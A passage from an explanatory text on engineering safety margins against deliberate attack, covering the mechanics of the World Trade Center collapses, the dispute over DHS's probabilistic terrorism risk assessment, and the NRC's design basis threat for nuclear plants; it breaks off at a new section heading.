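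The surviving columns now had less spare capacity. Bažant, Le and colleagues (2008) argue in *What Did and Did Not Cause Collapse of WTC Twin Towers* that some were probably carrying more than 88% of the load they could bear when cold, which would be a factor of safety below 1.14.

The impact had also cut the pipes that supplied the sprinklers and stripped fireproofing from much of the steel. Fireproofing on the burning floors was about 6 centimetres thick in the North Tower and averaged 2 centimetres in the South Tower, but NIST found that the difference did not matter because debris had dislodged so much of it in both towers.

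The fires made the floors sag and pull the outer columns inwards. According to Bažant and colleagues, some columns bowed by up to 1.4 metres over several storeys. The load at which a slender column buckles falls with the square of its unsupported length, so a column that buckles over three storeys can carry only a ninth as much as it could over one. As columns buckled on the south face of the North Tower and the east face of the South Tower, their neighbours became overloaded, and the top of each tower tilted and began to fall. The South Tower fell sooner because the aircraft had done more damage to its core and because fires burned early and persistently on its east side.

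Steel columns can fail without melting. Bare steel keeps only about a tenth of its strength at 1,000°C, the highest air temperature that NIST reported, and heavily loaded columns can fail at much lower temperatures. In NIST's tests, steel from the fire floors lost 19% of its yield strength at 250°C. Bažant and colleagues calculated that a column at that temperature would buckle after 2,400 hours at 30% of its failure load, but after one hour at 90%. Overloaded columns could therefore fail quickly in a fire that undamaged columns could have withstood for months. The temperatures the columns reached are uncertain because investigators could examine only about 1% of the columns from the fire floors.

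NIST judged that the towers would probably have survived both the impact damage and the fires if little or no fireproofing had come off. It also judged that a similar fire in an undamaged tower would probably not have brought it down. Fire tests of the floor system support the judgement about an undamaged tower. With fireproofing in place, the floors carried their full design load for more than two hours, longer than either tower stood after impact. The judgement about the damaged towers relies more on computer simulation. NIST simulated three versions of the damage and chose the most severe because it best matched the photographs and other physical evidence. That is a reasonable way to reconstruct what happened, but it leaves some doubt about what would have happened if the fireproofing had largely stayed on.

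As at Ronan Point, load and strength were not independent. The impact increased the load on the surviving columns, exposed them to heat and disabled the sprinklers. Extra fireproofing or a second set of sprinkler pipes would have helped only if it had survived the same impact.

### Why the reserve could not stop the falling top

Once the columns of one storey gave way, everything above them dropped onto the floors below. Bažant and Zhou submitted a first explanation of what followed two days after the attack. Their calculation treats the lower part of the tower as a spring with stiffness k, which the upper part, of weight W, would compress by the static deflection δ = W/k if it rested there gently. The energy balance is the same as for a suddenly removed column, except that the weight falls through a height h before it compresses the spring by x:

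W(h + x) = ½k·x²

The peak force on the spring is k·x, and its ratio to the weight is k·x/W = x/δ. Replacing k with W/δ and solving the quadratic equation gives

peak force / weight = 1 + √(1 + 2h/δ)

With no drop, h is zero and the ratio is 2, as it was for the lost column. For the North Tower, Bažant and Zhou estimated that 58,000 tonnes fell through one 3.7-metre storey onto a structure with a stiffness of 71 billion newtons per metre. The static deflection is then about 8 millimetres, and the ratio is about 31. The other rows of the table use the same deflection.

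| Height of the drop | Peak force divided by weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 cm | 2.9 |
| 10 cm | 6 |
| 50 cm | 12 |
| 3.7 m (one storey) | 31 |

If the columns could carry three times the weight above them, they could stop that weight without permanent damage after a fall of only 12 millimetres. Thicker columns would have helped less than the table suggests, because they are stiffer, which makes δ smaller and the peak force larger. To stop a fall of one storey elastically, the columns would have needed about a hundred times as much steel, even ignoring the weight of the added steel.

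Steel columns can absorb much more energy by bending permanently, so Bažant and Zhou made a second estimate that allows for this. To crush the next storey, the upper part has to fall through at least two storeys in all, which releases about 4.2 billion joules. That is 8.4 times the roughly 0.5 billion joules that the crumpling columns could absorb. Bažant and Zhou assumed that the steel never fractured and that every column took an equal share of the impact, assumptions that favour survival. They expected errors of perhaps a factor of 2, which would not change the conclusion.

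Later work corrected several details of Bažant and Zhou's analysis. They had assumed that the steel reached more than 800°C. Bažant and Verdure dropped this figure as groundless, though the energy calculation did not depend on it. Bažant and Zhou had also described the collapse as almost a free fall, lasting about nine seconds. Bažant and colleagues found that the video and seismic records show a slower fall, and used this to rebut claims that explosives brought down the towers. NIST also found no evidence for those claims.

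*Mechanics of Collapse of WTC Towers Clarified by Recent Column Buckling Tests* (2017) concludes from laboratory tests that the towers' columns could have absorbed up to 3.5 times as much energy as Bažant had calculated, if their ends were rigid and the steel did not fracture. Even then, the energy would have been 2.4 times what the columns could absorb (8.4 divided by 3.5). The real columns probably absorbed less than this upper limit, since it does not match the first two seconds of the video.

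Lalkovski and Starossek make a more basic correction, arguing that the overload of at least ten times applies to the floors but not to the columns below. The tall pieces of outer wall that briefly remained standing show that the falling mass sheared the floors off the columns, so the columns' strength did little to resist it.

The floors had a large factor of safety. NIST estimated that the connections of one floor could carry 29 million pounds, while the floor and its contents weighed 2.5 million. The factor of safety was nearly 12 against a load applied slowly and about 6 against one applied suddenly. But 12 storeys came down in the North Tower and 29 in the South Tower, which was more than one floor could carry.

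The columns might have withstood the impact better because the falling top was not rigid. A building that crumples lands piece by piece, like a chain dropped onto a table, instead of all at once as a rigid block would. When a length x of the chain has landed, the next links arrive at a speed of √(2gx), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stopping them takes a force equal to twice the weight of the chain already on the table. The table also supports that weight, so the total force on it is three times the weight of the landed chain.

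Lalkovski and Starossek find that the peak force, allowing for the resistance of the upper columns, is below three times the weight of the falling part, which is close to what the columns below could carry. A floor strong enough to pass the force to those columns might therefore have saved the lower part of the tower. They propose such floors every 10 to 20 storeys, each at least one storey deep. They do not claim that these floors would certainly have worked, because the force and the strength are both approximate and the margin between them is small.

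### The 1993 bombing and the Pentagon

The North Tower had survived an earlier attack. On 26 February 1993 a van carrying roughly half a tonne of explosive blew up in the car park beneath the complex. The explosion killed six people, injured about a thousand and destroyed several basement floors. The bomb-maker, Ramzi Yousef, said he had hoped to topple one tower onto the other.

The thickness of the steel was probably one reason the tower survived the bombing. According to Bažant and colleagues, the plates of the outer columns were up to 125 millimetres thick near the base but only 10 millimetres thick at the level of the aircraft impact. The bomb exploded where the columns carried the most weight but were also strongest. It also started no fire comparable to those of 2001.

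The tower's survival of the 1993 bombing did not make it safe against other kinds of attack. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle and the main planner of the 2001 attacks, reportedly told interrogators that the bombing had taught him to look beyond explosives. Statements made in custody like his are weak evidence, but if his account is true, he chose a different load because the earlier one had failed.

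On the morning the towers fell, hijackers also flew a Boeing 757 into the Pentagon. A relatively small part of the building collapsed about 20 minutes later, according to ASCE's *Engineers assess hazards amid World Trade Center debris after 9/11* (2026). The damaged part stood for less time than either tower, but the collapse did not spread far. Paul Mlakar, an engineer on the team that studied the building, attributes this to the continuity of its structure and the way its designers had reinforced the columns in the 1940s.

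These are much the same features that the Murrah Building lacked. But the Pentagon has only five storeys, so it had far less weight to fall than the towers did. The comparison supports Mlakar's explanation but doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reinforcement and how much from the height.

### Time to escape

The towers' reserve of strength kept them standing long enough for most people inside to leave. NIST estimates that 17,400 people were in the buildings and that 87% of them escaped, including 99% of those below the impact floors. If the towers had fallen on impact, most of the roughly 15,000 survivors would have died.

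Few people above the impact could use this time to escape. In the North Tower, the aircraft destroyed all three stairways, which were close together at that level, and trapped 1,355 people. In the South Tower, the stairways were further apart, and one remained barely passable. Eighteen people from above the impact zone escaped down it, while 619 in or above the zone died.

The number of lives saved by the delay also depended on how full the buildings were. They were between a third and half full that morning, and by the last 20 minutes before the North Tower fell, the flow of people leaving it had slowed considerably. NIST estimates that with 20,000 people in each tower, a full evacuation would have taken just over three hours and about 14,000 people might have died. The structural reserve would have been the same, but the stairs would have been too narrow for that many people to get out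 in the time it provided.

The delay also allowed rescuers to enter buildings that were about to fall. The dead included 343 firefighters and 71 law enforcement officers. There was little warning of collapse, so nobody could plan the rescue around how long the towers would stand.

### Whether designers should plan for such attacks

Robertson opposed designing ordinary buildings to resist aircraft. In a 2005 lecture, he called the idea "crazy" and said such a building would have no windows, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Robertson recounts role engineering twin towers*. Years later, in the interview *Twin Towers engineer blamed himself after 9/11*, he said, "Buildings should be built for people, not for attacks." Bažant and Zhou also considered it nearly impossible to design a tall building for this sort of attack, and doubted that anyone would want to work in a hardened tower with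 tiny windows.

Robertson's case is stronger because attackers can choose the load. If a tower had been designed for a fully fuelled 767, attackers could have used a Boeing 747, which can weigh more than twice as much. Secure cockpit doors protect every building from hijacked airliners, but not from other kinds of attack.

Other engineers think designers should consider a wider range of attacks. Vicki Arbitrio, a structural engineer who worked at the site, told ASCE that nobody had expected an aircraft impact to be intentional, and that designers now need to learn how newer technologies might affect a structure. Lalkovski and Starossek complain that research since 2001 has concentrated on preventing the first failure and has given little attention to stopping a collapse once it has begun. The strengthened floors they propose would work whatever had destroyed the columns above. But these floors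 would take up 5% to 10% of a tower's storeys, though some could perhaps hold machinery. An attacker who also damaged the lower part of the tower might still bring it down.

The two sides disagree less about cheaper measures. Bažant and Zhou themselves recommended research into ways to delay collapse and better protect stairwells. They also proposed limiting how much of a building could fall if it lost a minority of the columns on one floor. NIST left owners and public officials to decide which tall buildings need stricter requirements because of their symbolic status, function or design. American rules require designers of new nuclear reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, but ordinary building codes do not.

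NIST made 30 recommendations in 2005. By September 2006 the International Code Council, whose model codes many states and cities adopt, had proposed 19 changes, according to Nextgov's *NIST addresses ‘alternative theories’ on WTC collapse* (2006). The 2009 edition of the International Building Code required an additional stairway in most non-residential buildings taller than 420 feet (128 metres). It also required fireproofing in buildings that tall to stick to the steel about seven times as firmly as the usual minimum. The stronger bond should reduce the amount of fireproofing lost to vibration and everyday knocks, but it might not hold against debris moving at hundreds of miles an hour.

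Arbitrio told ASCE that New York City now requires independent engineers to review the design of new buildings. Engineers also completed a national standard for protecting buildings against explosions, now called ASCE/SEI 59-22. Mlakar was preparing for a telephone call about the need for such a standard when the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center. He sees the standard as a basis for designing public buildings and does not think that every building needs to resist a blast.

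## The dispute over giving terrorist attacks a probability

Engineers who doubt that every building needs to resist a blast still have to say which buildings do, and that seems to depend on how likely an attack is. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and scientists who reviewed its work on biological weapons had a long dispute over whether anyone can usefully estimate this likelihood. The dispute concerned agents such as anthrax, but the same arguments apply to truck bombs.

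In April 2004 the White House ordered DHS to assess the threat of biological attack every two years. According to the National Research Council, DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk to help officials decide which defences to pay for.

The contractor, Battelle, used an event tree, which splits a disaster into a series of forks with a probability for each branch. In slides that DHS (2008) later attached to its reply to the reviewers, Battelle called this a direct extension of the method used for nuclear power plants. In a reactor accident, for example, a pipe breaks, then a pump either starts or fails to start. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that accident, and multiplying that by the harm gives its share of the risk. Battelle's tree began with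 how often a terrorist group would start an attack and continued through the choice of agent and target to the release and the medical response. Experts supplied a probability for each option a terrorist could choose, as they would for whether a pump starts.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Much security work uses a shorter version of this calculation:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

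Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The product of the three is the expected loss. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, warn that multiplying average values can greatly understate the risk if the three factors rise and fall together, as they do when attackers prefer vulnerable and valuable targets.

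Suppose an attacker will strike one of ten buildings this year. An attack on building A has an 80% chance of succeeding and killing 200 people, so the expected toll is 160 deaths. An attack on B has a 50% chance of killing 200, for an expected toll of 100. An attack on any of the other eight has a 10% chance of killing 10, for an expected toll of 1.

| Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Average vulnerability (21%) times average consequence (48 deaths) | 10 |
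| Each building separately, with a 1 in 10 chance of attack | 27 |
| The attacker chooses the building with the highest expected toll | 160 |

An analyst can get 160 from the formula by giving A a threat of 1 and the other buildings 0, but these threat values are correct only while A is the best target. If guards cut A's vulnerability to 10%, its expected toll falls to 20. If the analyst reruns the formula with the old threat values, the guards appear to save 140 lives, but the attacker will now choose B, so the guards save only 60. Bier, Cox and Azaiez give the example of installing equipment in every American post office to sterilise mail against anthrax, after which the next attacker might simply have used a private courier.

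DHS applied the formula to chemical plants through a system called RAMCAP. Its simpler version scores vulnerability and consequence in steps. Each step up represents multiplication by a fixed factor, so the scores are added rather than multiplied. The steps can rank risks in the wrong order. If each step covers a factor of ten, a plant with a 90% vulnerability and 900 possible deaths scores one point less than a plant with a 12% vulnerability and 1,100 possible deaths, even though the expected deaths from an attack are 810 at the first plant and 132 at the second.

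### What the reviewers objected to

In 2006, DHS asked the National Research Council to review its assessment, and the final report came out in 2008. The Council's committee objected that DHS had relied entirely on experts to estimate the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee did not reject event trees altogether, but asked DHS to explore other models as well. It also reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised against basing any decision on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected these problems.

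In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the committee used the attacks of 11 September to illustrate the problem. Experts using the DHS method would have given one small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

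The multiplication is valid in itself. If terrorists make five choices with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible plots, so most must have a tiny probability. If all were equally likely, a plot that would kill 3,000 people would add only 0.03 to the expected deaths from an attack. But treating them as nearly equally likely would be a mistake, because terrorists who look for the deadliest plot will choose it far more often than once in 100,000 attacks.

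The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 report, outlines three models that calculate the terrorists' choice. One keeps the tree but replaces the experts' probabilities at the terrorists' forks with whichever option does the most expected damage. Another is based on game theory. The third has three stages, and its aim can be written as

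min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The government first chooses defences d, which the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses the attack a that will do the most damage despite these defences. Finally, the government limits the damage with measures m that it has already paid for. For example, it can distribute a vaccine after an attack only if it bought the vaccine beforehand.

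### The case for estimating probabilities

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts, defended the DHS approach in a note attached to the department's reply. In 2010 they published a longer version with three co-authors, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. They argue that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know. A pump's failure rate holds for a certain standard of maintenance, and the probability of an attack holds for certain defences and for terrorists with certain aims and abilities. These conditions may be harder to spell out for terrorism, but Ezell and his colleagues see no fundamental difference. If the defences change, analysts must re-estimate the probabilities.

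They also argue that officials need numbers to compare dangers and to weigh the benefit of a countermeasure, which is the reduction in expected loss. Relative judgements may be enough for some purposes. Even if nobody can say how likely terrorists are to use a radiological weapon in the next ten years, many experts would agree that they are more likely to use one than a nuclear bomb, which is harder to build or obtain.

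In its review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It said the analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. DHS also objected that the committee's models amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists always know which choices will do the most damage. It said that even the American government could not always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believed an attack would achieve, which DHS considered unobtainable.

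The committee partly answered this objection by arguing that if the defender plans for an attacker who maximises deaths and the real attacker wants something else, the real toll should be lower than the model's. But this does not remove the objection, because money spent defending against the worst conceivable attack cannot also be spent defending against attacks that terrorists are more likely to attempt.

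DHS supported its case with a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed with Ezell and von Winterfeldt that probabilistic methods are useful for terrorism. The other two, including Bier, had reservations about using only these methods and wanted to supplement them. The poll is weak evidence for the 2006 assessment because DHS commissioned it, Ezell and von Winterfeldt reported the results themselves, and the questions were about the method in general.

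Estimating the probabilities again after every change in the defences is also difficult. An agency that can fortify any combination of ten buildings has 1,024 options, and the experts would have to give an attack probability for every building under each option before the agency could choose the best. A model of the attacker's choice of target can calculate all these probabilities from one set of assumptions.

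### An attacker who investigates first

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and Tony Cox replied to Ezell's group in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that the defender's probabilities are conditional on the wrong information, because terrorists act on what they themselves know, including what they find out just before an attack.

In their example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans and cares only about success. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one plan or, by splitting the budget, to 200,000 for both.

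If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the attacker's better choice, so the defender should spend everything on protecting against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, the defender also has to consider A. There is a 0.6 probability that B will work, in which case the attacker carries it out and succeeds. In the remaining 0.4, the attacker tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The overall probability of a successful attack by plan A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

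With no defence, the expected death toll is (0.6 + 0.12) × 1,000,000 = 720,000. Defending only B reduces it to 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000, which saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the defence reduces it to 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000, which saves 576,000.

The last column of the table covers an attacker who can investigate both plans, chooses A if both would work, and gives up if neither would.

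| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate | If the attacker can investigate B | If the attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out cannot tell which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend a robust choice, meaning the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to be unable to investigate, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths.

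The standard advice to defend the likelier target holds if research cannot change the attacker's choice of target. Suppose research would only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25. B would still be the attacker's better target in every case, so the defender should spend everything on protecting B.

The advantage of splitting the budget is fairly small when the attacker can investigate only B, and it depends on how well a divided defence works. If a successful attack killed 250,000 people under the split defence, instead of 200,000, both options would save 540,000 lives. But the attacker in the example also doesn't care how many people die. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see that B was defended would switch to A, with an expected toll of 300,000. Splitting the budget would then be better even if the attacker could investigate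 nothing.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. Their figures do not support this. The attacker gives up 28% of the time, but an attack succeeds with probability 0.72, compared with 0.6 if the attacker cannot investigate at all.

The threat formula can give the right answer in this example if its inputs are right. When the attacker can investigate B, the threat is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. The vulnerability is 0.3 for A but 1 for B, because the attacker carries out B only after learning that it will work. Keeping the original vulnerability of 0.6 for B would count the uncertainty twice. But to find the right inputs, an analyst must first work out what the attacker will know. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees can include the attacker's knowledge, but they complain that analysts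 leave it out.

### Rankings and records that mislead

A published risk estimate can change the risk. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the list might avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. The attacker then chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might try whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

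Both examples apply only if the attacker can read the ranking. DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret, which reduces the problem, although terrorists may be able to infer some of the ranking from the defences it leads to.

The attacker's patience also affects vulnerability, even when the target and its guards stay the same. Suppose the chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes as soon as it reaches 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who holds out for 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time.

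Even a long record of attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invent the following figures for two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is nearly twice as likely as A to succeed for either group, but a defender who sees only the last row will strengthen the defences against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers usually chose it. If stronger defences push them towards B, their success rate will rise. The example is somewhat artificial, since it needs a reason, such as cost, for elite attackers to have so rarely tried the better method. Still, it shows that even a record of many past attacks doesn't reveal how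 attackers will respond to a new defence.

### Calculating the attacker's best response

Bier, Cox and Azaiez take a middle position. They use the engineers' reliability models to estimate the outcome of a given attack against a given defence. In a separate model, the attacker sees the defences and chooses the best response, so the defender picks the defences that make that response least damaging. Levelling up the weakest site is one result of this approach.

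They stop short of full game theory, in which each side also reasons about what the other believes. They think such models can rely on unrealistic assumptions about how well people calculate, and that their predictions have been only moderately accurate in experiments. Once the analyst has worked out the best choices for both sides, an event tree can still represent the result.

Sometimes the defender's best choice is to act at random. If one guard has to protect two equally valuable doors and always stands at the same one, the attacker will use the other. If the guard tosses a coin each night to choose a door, the attacker will meet the guard half the time, whichever door they try. A risk calculation can then use a probability of one half, which comes from the defender's own plan rather than from a guess about the attacker.

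Adversarial risk analysis brings back some expert judgement. Rios and Rios Insua apply it to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender estimates the attacker's aims and beliefs and uses them to calculate the probability of each attack. Suppose analysts are 70% confident that a group wants to kill as many people as possible and will therefore attack a station, and 30% confident that it wants publicity and will attack a monument. The attack probabilities are then 70% for the station and 30% for the monument. If guards make the station so hard to attack that the group would prefer the monument whatever its aim, the defender can recalculate the probabilities as 0% and 100% without interviewing the analysts again.

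### How likely an attack must be for protection to pay

Best-response models usually assume that an attack will occur. The committee recommended deleting the first stage of the DHS tree, which estimated how often terrorists would start an attack. Without this stage, DHS could use the model to decide how to divide a budget but not how large the budget should be. DHS could not use its 2006 assessment to set the size of the budget either, because it had scaled the results so that the total risk came to 100. A disease agent with a score of 20 might account for two expected deaths a year or 2,000. DHS replied that senior officials had asked only for relative risks.

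The owner of a building has to decide whether to pay for protection at all. Mark Stewart, who calculated load factors for vehicle bombs, the political scientist John Mueller and their colleagues favour asking how likely an attack would have to be for the protection to pay. This break-even probability is

p = cost of protection / (loss from an attack × share of the loss that the protection prevents)

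The piers and deep beams that engineers later designed for the Murrah Building would have cost $2.37 million and might have prevented about 150 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the design's benefit in an attack would be $1.5 billion, before counting any reduction in damage to the building. The design would therefore be worth its cost if the chance of such an attack were at least 1 in 630 over the building's life, or about 1 in 32,000 a year over fifty years, ignoring interest.

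The owner only needs to know whether the real probability is above or below this threshold. If the country suffers one such attack every twenty years and 1,000 buildings are equally likely targets, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being attacked in a given year, and the piers are worth buying. With 10,000 such buildings, the chance for each falls to 1 in 200,000, and the piers are too expensive. An owner who refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to buy the piers, and one who buys them is acting as if the probability were above the threshold.

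This calculation also depends on how attackers respond to the piers. If they bring a larger bomb and the piers prevent only half as many deaths as expected, the break-even probability doubles to about 1 in 16,000 a year, and the piers are no longer worth their cost even with 1,000 likely targets. If attackers switch to an unprotected building, a break-even figure for one building can overstate the value of protection to the country, even if it is right for the owner.

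### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree that terrorists adapt and that attack probabilities depend on the defences. They disagree about whether intelligence analysts or models can better predict how terrorists will adapt. Analysts may overlook a plot that no group has yet shown interest in, while a model that always finds the deadliest plot may assume that terrorists know more than they do.

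Little evidence is available to settle this dispute. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses, but that research covered political events in general. Game theory has had limited success in experiments, which is a reason to be cautious about models too.

They also disagree about what to do when it is uncertain how much the attacker knows. Ezell and his colleagues would average over the possibilities and minimise the expected loss. Brown and Cox would prepare for the worst one, which protects better against a well-informed attacker but costs more if the attacker knows little.

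The better approach probably depends on the decision. A defender dividing money among targets that the same attacker could reach needs a model of the attacker's response, because strengthening one target makes the others more attractive. A defender deciding whether to spend the money at all needs at least a rough estimate of how often attacks will occur, based on past attacks and expert judgement, because such a model cannot provide one.

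## Nuclear plants: protection against an attacker of stated strength

A defender may be able to estimate how strong an attacker could be without knowing how likely an attack is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, specifies the strength of attack that every plant must be able to withstand. The government is mainly responsible for protecting plants against anything stronger.

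### When a margin protects against attack

A margin protects against deliberate attack if the cheapest route to success costs more than the attacker can spend, or more than success is worth to the attacker, for as long as the system is in use. If C is the attack cost, B the most the attacker can spend and V the value of success to the attacker, the condition is

C > min(B, V) throughout the system's life

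Suppose that three routes into a plant require 6, 9 and 15 units of resources, and that the attacker has 3. The attacker needs only the easiest route, so the plant's factor of safety is 6/3 = 2. If attackers' resources grow by 5% a year and the defences stay the same, this margin lasts about 14 years. An American reactor's initial licence lasts 40 years, and the factor would have to start at about 7 for the margin to last that long.

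An attacker who might fail also has to consider the chance of success. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who protects several targets without knowing which of them the attacker values most. Bier (2005), in a summary with the same main title, adds a cost of attacking, K, which includes retaliation and lost opportunities as well as money. The attacker strikes a target only if the value of success times the chance of success exceeds K. If success is worth 10 and K is 3, the defender can deter the attack by cutting the chance of success below 30%. Raising K above 10 would deter the attack even if success were certain.

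Deterrence is less reliable against people who expect to die in the attack, because they may not fear prison or retaliation. The plant's protection then has to depend on limits to the force they can bring.

### Why the number of targets matters

Bier's summary also reports that, as the number of targets grows, a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is bounded. Suppose an attacker will strike one of N equally attractive targets and do 100 units of damage if the attack succeeds. Protection costs 2 units per target and cuts the chance of success from 100% to 50%. Protecting every target reduces the expected damage by 50 units and costs 2N, so it is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 25 targets. Protecting only a few mostly leads the attacker to choose an unprotected one.

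In *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, Bier and Gutfraind (2019) compare targets of very unequal value with targets that are nearly alike. For the first case, they use estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, in millions of dollars, and treat each area as a single target. For the second, they invent ten similar values. They assume that a defended target is completely safe. The table is based on their figures.

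| Targets | Attacker's choice | Expected loss with no defence | Expected loss with the most valuable target defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | Most valuable undefended target | 413 | 115 |
| Very unequal | Random | 72 | 31 |
| Nearly alike | Most valuable undefended target | 719 | 712 |
| Nearly alike | Random | 631 | 559 |

Defending one of several nearly identical targets protects more against a random threat than against an informed attacker, who attacks another one instead.

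Reactors are unusually dangerous targets, and there are few of them. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 103 reactors at 65 sites. An attacker who wants to cause a radioactive release may find one site about as good as another, so protecting only some of them would achieve little. A common standard also helps with another problem in Bier's summary. Owners who each decide for themselves tend to spend too much in total, because some of their spending diverts attackers to their neighbours. But the NRC's standard can't stop attackers from turning to targets outside the NRC's authority, such as chemical plants.

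One limitation of the model is that it leaves out how much effort the attacker makes. In *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, Hausken (2014) includes this effort and points out that protecting anything requires some information about the attacker's resources.

### The attacker in the regulations

NRC calls its description of the attacker a design basis threat, a term that planners of military buildings also use. According to NRC, the design basis threat has been part of its regulations since 1979. The agency added vehicle bombs after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. It strengthened the assumed threat again in April 2003 in response to the 11 September attacks.

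The public outline of the threat is in 10 CFR 73.1, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Purpose and scope*. The assumed attackers are well trained, armed with automatic weapons and explosives, and willing to kill or be killed. They may attack in several groups and have help from an insider. The threat also includes cyber attacks and vehicle bombs on land and water. The NRC keeps the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and other details confidential.

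GAO reports that the commissioners wanted guards to prevent these attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. A plant does not have to defeat the attackers militarily, because private guards have no legal right to use the offensive tactics that might require.

NRC's analysts based the number of attackers on the size of groups in earlier attacks around the world. They considered a larger number but thought that a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it could strike. If each member independently had a 5% chance of giving the plot away, the authorities would discover a group of ten 40% of the time and a group of forty 87% of the time. The need for secrecy therefore limits an attacker's strength even when money and recruits are plentiful. The analysts also judged that several teams like those of 11 September would not necessarily all attack one plant. This judgment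 is harder to support from past attacks, and in 2005 Congress told NRC to consider large, coordinated teams.

### Whether cost shaped the stated attacker

In January 2003 NRC sent a draft description of the new threat to the industry and other interested parties. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It argued that such a large bomb was unlikely, that the police would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land for enough standoff. NRC's staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. The commissioners later removed two more weapons that the staff had recommended including.

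GAO concluded that this process created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. The staff had changed the draft even though the intelligence had not changed. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable to expect of private guards, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for deciding this. The Department of Energy had similar intelligence, but the threat it defined for its own comparable sites included weapons that NRC left out.

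NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. It had consulted the industry while the analysis was still under way in order to finish sooner after 11 September. It also said that the commissioners had explained their decisions in the voting record, and that detailed criteria would restrict their discretion. GAO found in the record that individual commissioners had used different criteria.

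The evidence does not show that the industry dictated the result. The staff kept an insider who takes part in the violence as part of the assumed threat, although the institute estimated that protecting against one would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra personnel. The commissioners then let plants reduce this threat through background checks and other employee screening.

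Still, cost was clearly part of the argument. The institute estimated that defending against one of the disputed weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the attacks, about $18 million per site. Assuming a radioactive release would do $50 billion of damage, spending $2 million a year at a site would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual chance of a release there by at least 1 in 25,000.

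A regulator may reasonably decide that a defence against a particular weapon is too expensive for a plant to provide. But if it leaves that weapon out of the stated threat, a plant that meets the standard can seem safe against every credible attacker, even though attackers may still be able to obtain the weapon. If the regulator estimated the attacker's strength separately from deciding who pays for the defence, officials with access to the confidential details, at least, could see which threats the standard leaves out.

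NRC later assigned the first review of industry comments to a branch other than the one that assesses threats. In March 2007 it published a revised rule on the design basis threat. GAO has since closed all its recommendations from the audit as implemented.

### Staged attacks

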